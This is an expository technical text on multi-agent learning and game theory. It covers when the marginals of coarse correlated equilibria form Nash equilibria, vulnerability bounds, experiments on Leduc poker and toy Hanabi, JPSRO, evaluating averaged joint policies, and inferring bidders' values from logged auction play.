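Pairwise payoffs alone do not guarantee that the marginals are enough, because every two-player game is a polymatrix game with a single pair. The crossing game, in which the drivers take turns, is a counterexample.

A constant sum alone does not make the marginals enough either. Cai and Daskalakis point out that we can turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who has only one action and receives −(u_1 + u_2). This player has no effect on the other two, so if the marginals were not enough in the original game, the same is true of the new one.

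In MacQueen and Wright's matching game, where the players prefer different actions, the dummy player gets −1 when the other two players match and 2 when they do not. If players 1 and 2 alternate between their two ways of matching, the corrections are as follows.

| | Regret | C_i | D_i | Marginal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Player 2 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
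| Dummy | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The C_i now sum to zero, but the dummy's D_i is 1.5 because its payoff depends on the combination of the other two players' actions. That value is exactly enough to keep the marginal gaps of players 1 and 2 at 0.25 each.

The constant-sum condition can be relaxed slightly. The proof needs the total payoff to have the same expected value under the joint distribution and under the product of marginals. This is also true if the total is a sum of terms that each depend on only one player's action. For example, the theorem still holds if each action in a constant-sum game also reduces the player's payoff by its own fixed amount, which no other player receives.

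Other relaxations of the zero-sum condition do not preserve this result. Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number does not change its incentives, so the marginals are still enough in a rescaled two-player zero-sum game. In a network of such games, the scales may differ from pair to pair, and rescaling a player's total payoff cannot undo this. Cai and Daskalakis proved that finding a Nash equilibrium in these networks is PPAD-hard, as hard as in an arbitrary game. The same is true if some pairs play zero-sum games and others have identical payoffs. Efficient algorithms can find a CCE of any polymatrix game, so its marginals cannot always be a Nash equilibrium in these networks unless PPAD problems can be solved efficiently.

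### Games that are nearly constant-sum polymatrix

Few games meet both conditions exactly. MacQueen and Wright call a game δ-constant-sum polymatrix if there is a constant-sum polymatrix game in which every player's payoff is within δ of its original payoff for every combination of actions. They proved that the marginals of any CCE then form a 2(n + 1)δ-Nash equilibrium. The argument moves to the nearby game and back:

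1. Changing the payoffs by at most δ changes the gain from any deviation by at most 2δ, so a CCE of the original game is a 2δ-CCE of the nearby game.
2. By the polymatrix theorem, its marginals form a 2nδ-Nash equilibrium of the nearby game.
3. Returning to the original payoffs adds at most another 2δ.

If the regrets are at most ε instead of zero, the same steps give a bound of nε + 2(n + 1)δ. For three players with δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.005, the marginals are within 0.095 of a Nash equilibrium. A linear program finds the smallest δ, but it needs constraints for every combination of actions, so it is practical only for small games.

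For two players, the bound based on the range of u_1 + u_2 is tighter than MacQueen and Wright's. In the tilted poker game with a 5% bonus, the range is 0.5 chips, which gives a bound of 0.5 chips. The smallest δ is 0.125, which gives a MacQueen and Wright bound of 0.75 chips.

A game can be far from this class overall but close to it in the part that learners play. MacQueen and Wright illustrate this with the game Bad Card, in which one of three players gets a bad card and the other two get good ones. If the player with the bad card calls, that player loses β when at least one opponent also calls and wins β when both fold. These payoffs are not sums over pairs of players. If they were, the payoff when both opponents call plus the payoff when both fold would equal the sum of the two payoffs when only one of them folds, but the first total is 0 and the second is −2β.

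However, folding a good card is dominated, so a learner that avoids dominated actions will stop doing it. Without those folds, the player who calls with the bad card always loses β, and the remaining game is exactly constant-sum polymatrix. MacQueen and Wright therefore also define δ relative to a set of strategies, such as those a particular algorithm learns.

### Equilibrium without safety

Even when the marginals are an exact Nash equilibrium, a player using its marginal may do badly against players who trained separately. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player the equilibrium payoff. Cai and colleagues show that this guarantee fails in constant-sum polymatrix games with more players.

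In a three-player example, players b and c choose heads or tails, while player a always plays heads. Player a wins 1 from b if their choices match, and b wins 1 from c if theirs match. Each payment reverses on a mismatch. In one Nash equilibrium, b plays tails, c plays heads, and c's payoff is 1. But b does equally well by switching to heads, which lowers c's payoff to −1. Tossing a fair coin would guarantee c an average of 0, yet c never does this in any Nash equilibrium.

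Strategies taken from different equilibria also may not form an equilibrium together. In the circle game, everyone playing heads is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone playing tails. But if the first player plays tails and the others play heads, the third player gets −2 and could get 2 by switching. Pooling training runs avoids this problem if everyone uses the pooled marginals, because the pooled joint policy is still a CCE and its marginals therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

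MacQueen and Wright measure the risk with vulnerability, which is a player's payoff when everyone uses their marginals minus its lowest payoff when the opponents switch to other strategies:

Vul_i(x̄) = u_i(x̄) − min over x_-i of u_i(x̄_i, x_-i).

The opponents may choose any strategies, but they randomise independently.

MacQueen and Wright's game Offense-Defense shows that vulnerability can be large at an equilibrium. Player 0 either relaxes or defends. Players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or each other. An attack on player 0 takes β if player 0 relaxes and nothing if player 0 defends. If player 1 attacks player 2 while player 2 is attacking player 0, player 1 takes β from player 2, and vice versa. When players 1 and 2 attack each other, neither gains. The payoffs when player 0 relaxes are:

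| Players 1 and 2 | Player 0 | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack each other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 attacks player 0, player 2 attacks player 1 | −β | 0 | β |
| Both attack player 0 | −2β | β | β |

It is a Nash equilibrium for player 0 to relax while players 1 and 2 attack each other. If player 1 attacked player 0 instead, it would gain β from player 0 but lose β to player 2, and player 0 already loses nothing. But if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0, each gains β and player 0 loses 2β. Defending would have protected player 0 without lowering its payoff, but a learner that nobody attacked in training would have no reason to prefer it.

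The problem is that the equilibrium depends on players 1 and 2 deterring each other from attacking. In the two-player game between players 0 and 1, player 1 would gain β by attacking. MacQueen and Wright call a set of strategies γ-subgame stable if no player can gain more than γ by changing strategy in any of its pairwise games, taken separately. For this equilibrium of Offense-Defense, the smallest such γ is β.

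If a constant-sum polymatrix game is γ-subgame stable at all its Nash equilibria, the marginals of any CCE have a vulnerability of at most (n − 1)γ. We can assume each pairwise game is constant-sum, so player i's loss to an opponent equals that opponent's gain, which is at most γ. Player i has at most n − 1 opponents, and its losses to them add up. In Offense-Defense the bound is 2β, which equals the loss in the example.

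For a game within δ of this class, the bound becomes

Vul_i(x̄) ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ,

provided that every 2nδ-Nash equilibrium of the nearby polymatrix game is γ-subgame stable. The bound also covers opponents who share a signal, because correlation gives them no advantage in the polymatrix game and the payoffs differ by at most δ for every combination of actions.

### Leduc poker and toy Hanabi

MacQueen and Wright tested these ideas on three-player Leduc poker, which has two betting rounds, one private card per player and one public card. They ran CFR+ 900 times from different random starts, for 1,000 iterations each, and divided the runs into 30 sets of 30. Taking each player's strategy from any run in a set gives 27,000 possible match-ups.

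For each set, they used gradient descent to fit a constant-sum polymatrix game. The procedure alternates between computing best responses in every pairwise game and adjusting the payoffs to reduce both the difference from the real payoffs in the match-ups and the gains from the best responses. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, and their highest values in any set were 0.021 and 0.009.

With three players, the vulnerability bound is 2γ + 2δ, or about 0.026 for the average values. MacQueen and Wright also measured the largest loss that any player suffered when its opponents came from other runs in the same set. The bounds were between 1.89 and 3.05 times this loss, averaging 2.51, so the losses were around 0.01. This is good evidence that separately trained copies of CFR+ can play against each other safely in Leduc poker.

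It is weaker evidence about other opponents. The strategies within a set played fairly similarly, with a total variation distance of at most 0.26 between their distributions over outcomes, and the set with the most varied strategies also had the highest vulnerability. The fitted game matches the real payoffs only for learned strategies, so we cannot put δ = 0.009 into the formula 2(n + 1)δ, which also has to cover deviations to strategies that nobody learned. MacQueen and Wright's earlier figure for CFR+, a gap of at most 0.013, comes instead from measuring the marginal gaps directly.

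Their toy version of the cooperative card game Hanabi gives the opposite result. Chance deals one of two hands, which only player 1 sees, and player 1 then sends one of two signals. Everyone gets 1 if players 2 and 3 both choose the action that fits the hand, and 0 otherwise. The signals have no fixed meaning, so the players have to settle on a convention in each training run.

MacQueen and Wright trained CFR 30 times for 10,000 iterations, and different runs learned opposite conventions. Players from the same run cooperated well, but combining players from different runs could lower the payoff from about 1 to about 0, a vulnerability of about 1. The closest polymatrix game gave every player 0.5 whatever they did, so δ = 0.5 and γ ≈ 0. The resulting bound of 1 matches the measured vulnerability, so a small γ alone does not indicate low vulnerability. MacQueen and Wright write in their main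 text that both δ and γ were much higher than in Leduc poker, but their detailed results show this only for δ.

Multiplayer Texas Hold'em is too large for such a test. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that self-play works well there because good players, human or trained, stay in a part of the game that is close to a subgame-stable, constant-sum polymatrix game. The Leduc results make this plausible, but nobody has yet shown it for Texas Hold'em.

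### Markov games

In a Markov game, the players' actions also determine the next state, so rewards that are zero-sum and pairwise in every state do not guarantee that the marginals of a CCE form a Nash equilibrium. Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, proved that the marginals do form one if, in addition, a single player controls the transition from each state, though this player may differ between states. If a correlated Markov policy is an ε-CCE of an n-player game of this kind, its marginals at each state and step form an nε-Nash equilibrium.

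This follows from the identity. If player i commits to its own policy, its rewards depend only on the other players' marginals, and the next state depends only on the marginal of whoever controls it. The deviation then has the same value against the joint policy as against the marginals, so D_i is zero. The C_i still sum to zero because the rewards sum to zero in every state.

The theorem fails with two controllers. In Kalogiannis and Panageas's counterexample, players 1 and 2 each choose a risky or a safe action at two consecutive steps. The risky action gives a reward of 1/20 and the safe action gives 0. If both choose the risky action in the first step, they move to a state where each loses 1/2. A dummy third player's rewards make the game zero-sum.

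Suppose that in each step a shared signal tells one of the two players, chosen at random, to take the risky action and the other to play safe. They never reach the bad state, and each earns 1/20 on average. Neither player can earn more by switching to a fixed policy, so this is a CCE. If each player samples independently from its own marginal, both take the risky action in the first step a quarter of the time, and each averages −13/160, or about −0.08. A player who switched to playing safe in the first step and taking the risky action in the second would earn 1/20, so the marginal gap is about 0.13. The rewards are pairwise, so the failure comes entirely from the transitions.

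Two players can share control in a more limited way. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023) characterises the transitions that keep the game pairwise whatever the values of later states. With more than two players, the transition probabilities must be sums of separate contributions from individual players, and only players who interact with everyone else can contribute. For example, a coin toss could decide whose action determines the next state. In the counterexample, the players reach the bad state only if both take the risk, so their influences multiply rather than add.

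The theorem covers only Markov policies, which excludes policies that keep a hidden episode number, like those from V-learning. Kalogiannis and Panageas left open the question of extending it to such policies. Developers who want to use the marginals therefore need an algorithm that outputs a Markov CCE. Efficient algorithms exist if the policy may change with the time step. Park and colleagues proved that finding an approximate stationary CCE, whose policy is the same at every visit to a state, is PPAD-hard unless one central player takes part in every interaction.

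In turn-based Markov games, the marginals of every Markov CCE form a Nash equilibrium, even without a zero-sum condition. Only one player's action matters in each state, so correlation within a state has no effect on rewards or transitions. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, explain that earlier proofs used this fact to show that stationary Markov CCEs are hard to find. Finding one would immediately give a stationary Nash equilibrium, which is hard to find in these games.

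Farina and colleagues then proved that finding a stationary Markov CCE is still hard when one player controls all the transitions and the marginals need not be an equilibrium. In these single-controller games, no-regret learning over whole policies efficiently produces a CCE, but it is a mixture that players need a shared seed to play. The hardness result means that no efficient algorithm is likely to turn such mixtures into stationary Markov CCEs in general.

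### Correlated equilibria without valuable information

Some polymatrix games without a constant sum also have correlated equilibria whose marginals are enough. Anagnostides and Zheng (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria*, study correlated equilibria in which recommendations have no value, meaning each player could earn as much with some fixed action, so no player has negative external regret. Hartline and two co-authors earlier introduced the idea for regulating pricing algorithms, which might otherwise profit from information about their competitors.

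The argument uses a game in which player 1 chooses a number x between 0 and 1, tries to match player 2's number y, and receives a payoff of 1 − (x − y)².

1. In a correlated equilibrium, each recommended x must be close to the average of y given that recommendation, or player 1 would choose a different number.
2. If recommendations have no value, this average must be nearly the same for every x, or player 1 would earn more by following them than with any fixed number.
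3. So x hardly varies, and there is almost no correlation to lose.

If the swap regret and the value of the recommendations are both at most ε, the mean squared distance between x and the overall average of y is at most 6ε.

Anagnostides and Zheng built such imitation into polymatrix games where each player interacts with at most three others. The marginals of any approximate equilibrium of this kind then form an approximate Nash equilibrium, so finding such an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard even at a fixed accuracy. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that it is PPAD-hard to find a correlated equilibrium in which every recommendation has the same expected payoff, even in polymatrix games with two actions per player.

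The marginals suffice in these games because of how the games are constructed, but they do not suffice in general. In Celli and colleagues' game with the actions Left and Right, the alternating joint play is a correlated equilibrium in which recommendations have no value, but its marginals are not an equilibrium.

The coarse version is much easier to reach. Anagnostides and Zheng point out that regret matching, with a suitable rule for ties, and follow-the-regularised-leader algorithms with a fixed learning rate never have negative regret. Their average joint play is therefore, up to a small error, a CCE in which recommendations have no value. In a two-player or polymatrix game, a player's marginal gap is its regret plus the payoff correction C_i. These learners' regrets lie between 0 and ε, so any marginal gap larger than ε must come from C_i, and further training will not remove it unless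 the correlation fades or stops affecting payoffs.

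## Testing and using an averaged joint policy

Developers can test and play the time-averaged joint policy μ̄ using only the players' strategies from each round, without a table of joint probabilities. With T rounds, n players and |A| actions per player, storing the strategies takes T × n × |A| numbers, while the joint table takes |A|^n. For ten players with ten actions each, 10,000 rounds of strategies take a million numbers, and the joint table takes 10 billion.

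### Measuring the CCE gap

The CCE gap of μ̄ is the largest external regret of any player, so we can compute it from this record:

1. For each round, compute every player's expected payoff when all players use their strategies from that round. Average over the rounds to get U_i.
2. For each player i and each action d, compute what d would have earned against the strategies the others used in that same round. Average over the rounds.
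3. Subtract U_i from player i's highest average in step 2. This is player i's regret.
4. Take the largest regret.

An analyst who tests the marginals does the reverse, averaging each player's strategies before computing payoffs. The two methods can give different results after only two rounds. In the earlier two-round example, player 1 plays a with probability 0.9 and then 0.3, and player 2 plays a with probability 0.8 and then 0.2. Suppose each player gets 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise.

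| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff over the two rounds | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Best fixed action | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Regret | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Payoff when both play their marginals | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Marginal gap | 0 | 0.1 |

The CCE gap is −0.08, so players who share a signal cannot gain by switching from μ̄ to a fixed action. The marginal gap of 0.1 means that if both players use their average strategies independently, player 2 gains by always playing a.

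Most software reports the marginal test as NashConv, the sum of the players' marginal gaps, or as exploitability, which is defined inconsistently. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) defines exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players, whereas *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses the word for the undivided sum in two-player games. The example's exploitability is therefore 0.05 under the first definition and 0.1 under the second.

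Definitions of the CCE gap also differ. In *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021) replace negative regrets with zero and add up the rest. Their gap is 0 exactly when the joint policy is a CCE, but it does not show the example's margin of 0.08.

As in joint strategy fictitious play, a program can keep running totals of the payoffs during training and report the CCE gap without storing any strategies. It still needs the strategies in order to play μ̄ afterwards.

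The CE gap is the relevant test if players will see their recommended action before deciding whether to follow it. For each action a, the analyst weights the rounds by the probability that the player chose a, and compares a's payoff with that of every replacement. In the example, whichever action a player is told to play, the other player is more likely than not to play the same one. Both players should therefore follow their recommendations, so μ̄ is a correlated equilibrium. The average policy need not be one when the learners only have vanishing external regret. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* notes that people often credit self-play with reaching correlated equilibria when it only reaches coarse ones.

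### Saving only some of the rounds

Long runs can produce more strategies than a program can store, especially if each one is a neural network. Saving rounds at regular intervals is risky when the players cycle. In the rock-paper-scissors game with costly ties, the players cycle through six steps, and each player averages a payoff of 0. If a program saves every second round, starting with the first, it keeps only the steps that player 1 wins. The saved policy gives player 1 an average payoff of 1 and player 2 an average of −1.

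Saving rounds at random avoids this problem. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to stray from the true average. For payoffs between 0 and 1, it implies that a random sample of m rounds has a CCE gap at most ε above that of the whole run, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(n|A|/δ).

For three players with ten actions each, and ε and δ both 0.05, about 5,120 rounds are enough however long the run was.

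### Training a best response against saved policies

In a large game, nobody can check every deviation, so developers train a new policy against the saved ones using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. They then measure how much reward the new policy earns.

At the start of each episode, the program should draw one round number and load every opponent's policy from that round. If the program draws a separate number for each opponent, the new policy trains against the product of the marginals. In the earlier betting game, where players 2 and 3 always match, the new policy would then learn to bet on a mismatch, which never happens. With a shared draw, it would learn to bet on a match.

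Estimating the payoff U_i also requires a shared draw, this time for all players, including player i. In two-player games, the choice between shared and separate draws matters only here, because a single opponent's policies have the same distribution either way. A developer who estimates U_i from separate draws measures the marginal gap instead of the regret.

If an episode has several steps, the program must use the same round number for all of them and must not show it to the new policy. The new policy should have memory, because the best deviation may depend on inferring the round number from the opponents' behaviour, as in the Markov games discussed earlier.

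A trained policy gives only a lower bound on the gap. If it gains 0.1, the CCE gap is at least 0.1, apart from sampling error. If it gains nothing, training may have missed a better deviation. If a developer trains several policies and reports the best, luck has probably inflated its score, so the developer should measure it again on new episodes.

### Joint policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which make best responses part of training. Each player has a growing list of policies. The program estimates the payoffs for every combination of listed policies, which defines a smaller meta-game whose actions are whole policies. A meta-solver then sets how often each player should use each policy. Every player trains a best response and adds it to its list. During this training, the program draws each opponent's policy separately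 from that opponent's own distribution.

Marris and colleagues developed a joint version, JPSRO, which keeps the correlation:

1. The meta-solver computes a CCE of the meta-game, which gives a probability for each combination of listed policies.
2. For each player, the program finds the policy that earns the most against the joint distribution of the other players' policies.
3. If any player would gain from its new policy, the program adds the new policies, fills in the missing payoffs and returns to step 1. Otherwise it stops.

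At that point, the joint distribution is a CCE of the full game, because step 2 searches all policies, not only the listed ones. The algorithm must stop, because every gain comes from a policy not yet on the list, and a finite game has finitely many deterministic policies. This takes exponential time in the worst case, although Marris and colleagues found it much faster in practice. For a correlated equilibrium, the program computes one best response for each policy a player might be told to use.

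The crossing game shows why the program has to keep the joint distribution. Suppose both drivers start with only Stop on their lists. Each one's best response is Go, so after one pass both lists contain both actions. The meta-solver can then put probability 1/2 on each of (Go, Stop) and (Stop, Go). This is the traffic light's distribution, which is a CCE, so the algorithm terminates. If the program kept only the marginals, each driver could gain by always stopping. But Stop is already on both lists, so the program would measure a gap and have no new policy to add.

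A meta-game usually has many CCEs, so the meta-solver also needs a rule for choosing among them. Marris and colleagues propose the one with the highest Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. This rule spreads probability as widely as the equilibrium conditions allow, always selects a single CCE, and requires only a quadratic program. Choosing the CCE with the highest total payoff can leave ties. In a constant-sum game, for example, every CCE has the same total.

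The JPSRO experiments used exact best responses in small games and ran for up to six hours each. In three-player Kuhn poker, several meta-solvers reached a CCE to within numerical accuracy. In Trade Comm, where two players with the same payoff must find compatible trades, all the exact CCE meta-solvers reached the best possible total payoff, and the traditional PSRO meta-solvers did not. These results do not show how JPSRO performs with approximate best responses, which large games require. Liu, Piliouras and colleagues (2024) address this gap with NeuPL-JPSRO, a version for games that need complex visual and motor skills. It transfers skills between policies instead of learning each from scratch, and it also converges to a CCE.

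The size of the payoff table limits the number of policies. With K policies for each of n players, the table has K^n entries, so 50 policies for each of four players give 6.25 million entries.

OpenSpiel, an open-source library, has code for both kinds of test. It supports general-sum games with any number of players and includes functions for computing exploitability (*open_spiel Documentation*, 2026). Its *Available algorithms* marks best-response computation and PSRO as thoroughly tested, and its example script *Joint Policy-Space Response Oracles* runs JPSRO on Kuhn poker and other games. Other functions measure the distance from a correlated equilibrium. They take a list of joint policies with probabilities, the form in which a training run stores μ̄. A developer who gives the average strategies to the exploitability function tests the product of marginals instead.

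### Shared and private indices

To play μ̄ after training, the players need the same randomly drawn round number in each game. They can agree on a random seed in advance, so that their programs generate the same numbers without further communication. If training ran for a million rounds, each game uses about 20 random bits. Celli and colleagues give examples of players who can communicate only before the game, including military units that cannot talk during a battle and bidders who collude in auctions where talking is illegal.

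If each player samples a round independently, they play the product of the marginals. In the costly-tie game, this lowers each player's average payoff from 0 to −2.

The players' records must also line up. Suppose both players use the shared number, but player 2's copy of the six-step cycle is a few steps ahead of player 1's because of a storage error:

| Steps by which player 2 is ahead | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
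|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | −6 | −6 |
| 4 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 |

An error of one step makes one player win every game, and an error of three steps makes the players tie every game. Players who draw their numbers privately are equally likely to be any number of steps apart, so the average over the six rows, −2, applies to them.

### Why players should not see the index

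Being able to follow a shared round number is different from being allowed to use it for deviations. A player who knows the round number t also knows the others' strategies in that round, and can best-respond to them. Its average gain is

(1/T) Σ_t max over d of u_i(d, x_-i^t) − U_i.

The maximum is inside the sum, so the player may pick a different action for each round. External regret allows only one action for all rounds, and swap regret allows replacements that depend only on the player's own action, so neither the CCE nor the CE condition limits the gain from knowing t.

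In the costly-tie game, the six-step cycle is a correlated equilibrium by a wide margin, because a player who sees only its own recommendation cannot tell which of two actions the other will play. But a player who also knows the step knows the other's exact action. In the three steps it would otherwise lose, it can switch to the winning action and gain 2, for an average gain of 1 per game.

A mediator can prevent this by drawing the round number, sampling every player's action and telling each player only its own action. Telling players their mixed strategies for the round can reveal the round number. In the two-round matching example, a player told to play a with probability 0.9 knows that it is round 1. Player 1 can then play a in round 1 and b in round 2, and match with probability 0.8 in both. This is 0.12 more than its average under μ̄, even though μ̄ is a correlated equilibrium when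 players see only their own actions.

A shared seed has the same weakness, since every player who knows the seed can compute the round number. A shared seed works when one developer runs all the players, or when their programs are fixed in advance. Rivals who can change their behaviour need a mediator. The mediator should draw a new number for every game, because otherwise players could infer the number from earlier games.

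Some joint policies are safe even if everyone sees the round number. When the two drivers take turns at the crossing, each day's pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium, so neither driver gains by deviating on any day. The right test therefore depends on what the players know when they choose:

| What a player knows before choosing | What the players play | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it must commit in advance | μ̄ | CCE gap |
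| Its own sampled action | μ̄ | CE gap |
| The shared round number | μ̄ | Average best-response gain, round by round |
| A round number it drew privately | Product of marginals | Marginal gap |

A signal also does not help players who disagree about which joint policy it refers to. Marris and colleagues point out that players need to agree on an equilibrium before the game, whether it is a Nash equilibrium or a CCE. A rule that selects a unique equilibrium, such as the one with the highest Gini impurity, would let players who know all the payoffs compute the same distribution separately.

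### Partners from other training runs

Agents often have no shared signal because their partners come from a different training run. Lanctot and colleagues measured the resulting loss with what they call joint-policy correlation. They repeated two-player training several times with different random seeds and paired player 1 from every run with player 2 from every run. The results form a square matrix in which each cell gives the two players' average total score over 100 episodes. The diagonal cells contain the pairs that trained together.

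The players were independent reinforcement learners, each treating the other as part of its environment. They played in a grid world where they could see only their surroundings. In laser tag they scored by hitting each other with a light beam, in the gathering game they collected apples, and in the pathfinding game both scored when both had reached their destinations. The last column below gives the loss for agents trained with a parallel version of PSRO, in which each new policy learns against a mixture of earlier ones.

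| Game | Score, same run | Score, different runs | Loss | Loss with mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% | 6% |
| Laser tag, medium map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% | 13% |
| Laser tag, large map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% | 15% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% | none |

(Lanctot and colleagues print losses of 62.5% and 8.2% for the medium map, but their average scores give 61% and 13%.)

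The matrix also gives the payoff correction for a pool of runs. The mean of the diagonal is the total score when both players use the same run number, and the mean of the whole matrix is the total score when each draws a run number privately. With D runs, the difference is (D − 1)/D times the gap between the diagonal and off-diagonal means. With five runs on the small laser tag map, the difference would be about 8.3 points per episode. It includes only the correlation from sharing a run number, because the players' final policies from any one run are independent.

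Training against mixtures greatly reduced the loss in laser tag, but it sometimes lowered the score of players who trained together. In pathfinding, where policies from different runs were already compatible, the same-run score fell from 108.73 to 90.15. Part of the benefit came from playing a mixture after training. When the agents played only their final policy, the loss rose to 14.7% on the small map and 27% on the medium map, but fell to 11.8% on the large map.

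A low marginal gap does not guarantee good results against particular opponents either. In two-player Leduc poker, a neural-network version of fictitious play eventually reached a lower NashConv than PSRO, but PSRO won more against fixed, weaker opponents. PSRO had trained its policies to exploit a range of opponents, while fictitious play had learned a safer strategy.

Later work has found the same problem in larger games. MacQueen and Wright recount that DORA, a program for Diplomacy without communication, played well against copies of itself but poorly against human-like agents. Their toy version of Hanabi, described earlier, is an extreme case. Developers who expect a policy to face unfamiliar partners should therefore test pairs of policies from separate training runs, since neither the CCE gap nor the marginal gap measures how well a policy plays with such partners.

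Another approach is to reduce the correlation during training. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (2025) trains the learning algorithm to produce less correlated play, which brings the marginals closer to a Nash equilibrium. The algorithm still converges to a CCE, and the paper bounds its distance from a Nash equilibrium in terms of the quantity this training minimises.

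### Inferring bidders' values from logged play

Analysts outside a game also need the joint record. In an online advertising auction, a researcher may see the bids without knowing what an advertisement is worth to each bidder. Classical methods for inferring that value assume that the bids form a Nash equilibrium, but automated bids often cycle. Hartline describes a method by Nekipelov and two co-authors that assumes only low regret.

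Let v be a bidder's unknown value for winning and r its unknown regret. For each alternative bid z, the analyst replays the auctions with z in place of the bidder's actual bids and leaves the others' bids unchanged. Let Δx(z) be the bidder's actual winning frequency minus its frequency with z, and Δp(z) the same difference in average payment. Having a regret of at most r means that

v Δx(z) − Δp(z) ≥ −r for every z.

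Each alternative bid rules out some pairs of value v and regret r. The remaining pairs form a convex set, and the analyst can choose the value with the lowest regret.

Each bidder's bid frequencies are not enough for this calculation. Suppose two bidders compete in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Bids are whole numbers, and bidder 2 wins ties. Bidder 1 bids 2 or 4, each half the time, and bidder 2 bids 1 or 3, each half the time. The table compares the results of two possible histories with the result of assuming that the bids were independent.

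| How the bids coincide | Bidder 1 wins | Average payment | Lowest possible regret | Bidder 1's value at that regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1, 4 against 3 | Always | 3 | −1 | 6 or more |
| 2 against 3, 4 against 1 | Half the time | 2 | 1 | 2 to 6 |
| Independently | Three quarters of the time | 2.5 | 0 | Exactly 6 |

In the first history, low regret gives only a lower limit on bidder 1's value, because bidder 1 always wins. In the second, bidder 1 has a regret of at least 1 whatever its value, because always bidding 2 would have won just as often at half the price. An analyst who had only the separate frequencies would infer a value of exactly 6 and no regret, and would be overconfident in both cases.

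The analyst also needs to know the auction's rules. If the bidders learn only from the results of their own bids, the analyst needs their exploration probabilities too, and the limits on v and r become statistical estimates. Hartline reports that Nisan and Noti (2017) obtained a single estimate for each bidder by assuming that values with lower regret are more likely. Their predictions were better than those of classical models on data from several experiments with human subjects. Noti and Syrgkanis (2021) found that a related method was better than classical econometric methods at predicting advertisers' behaviour after changes such as a shift in supply.
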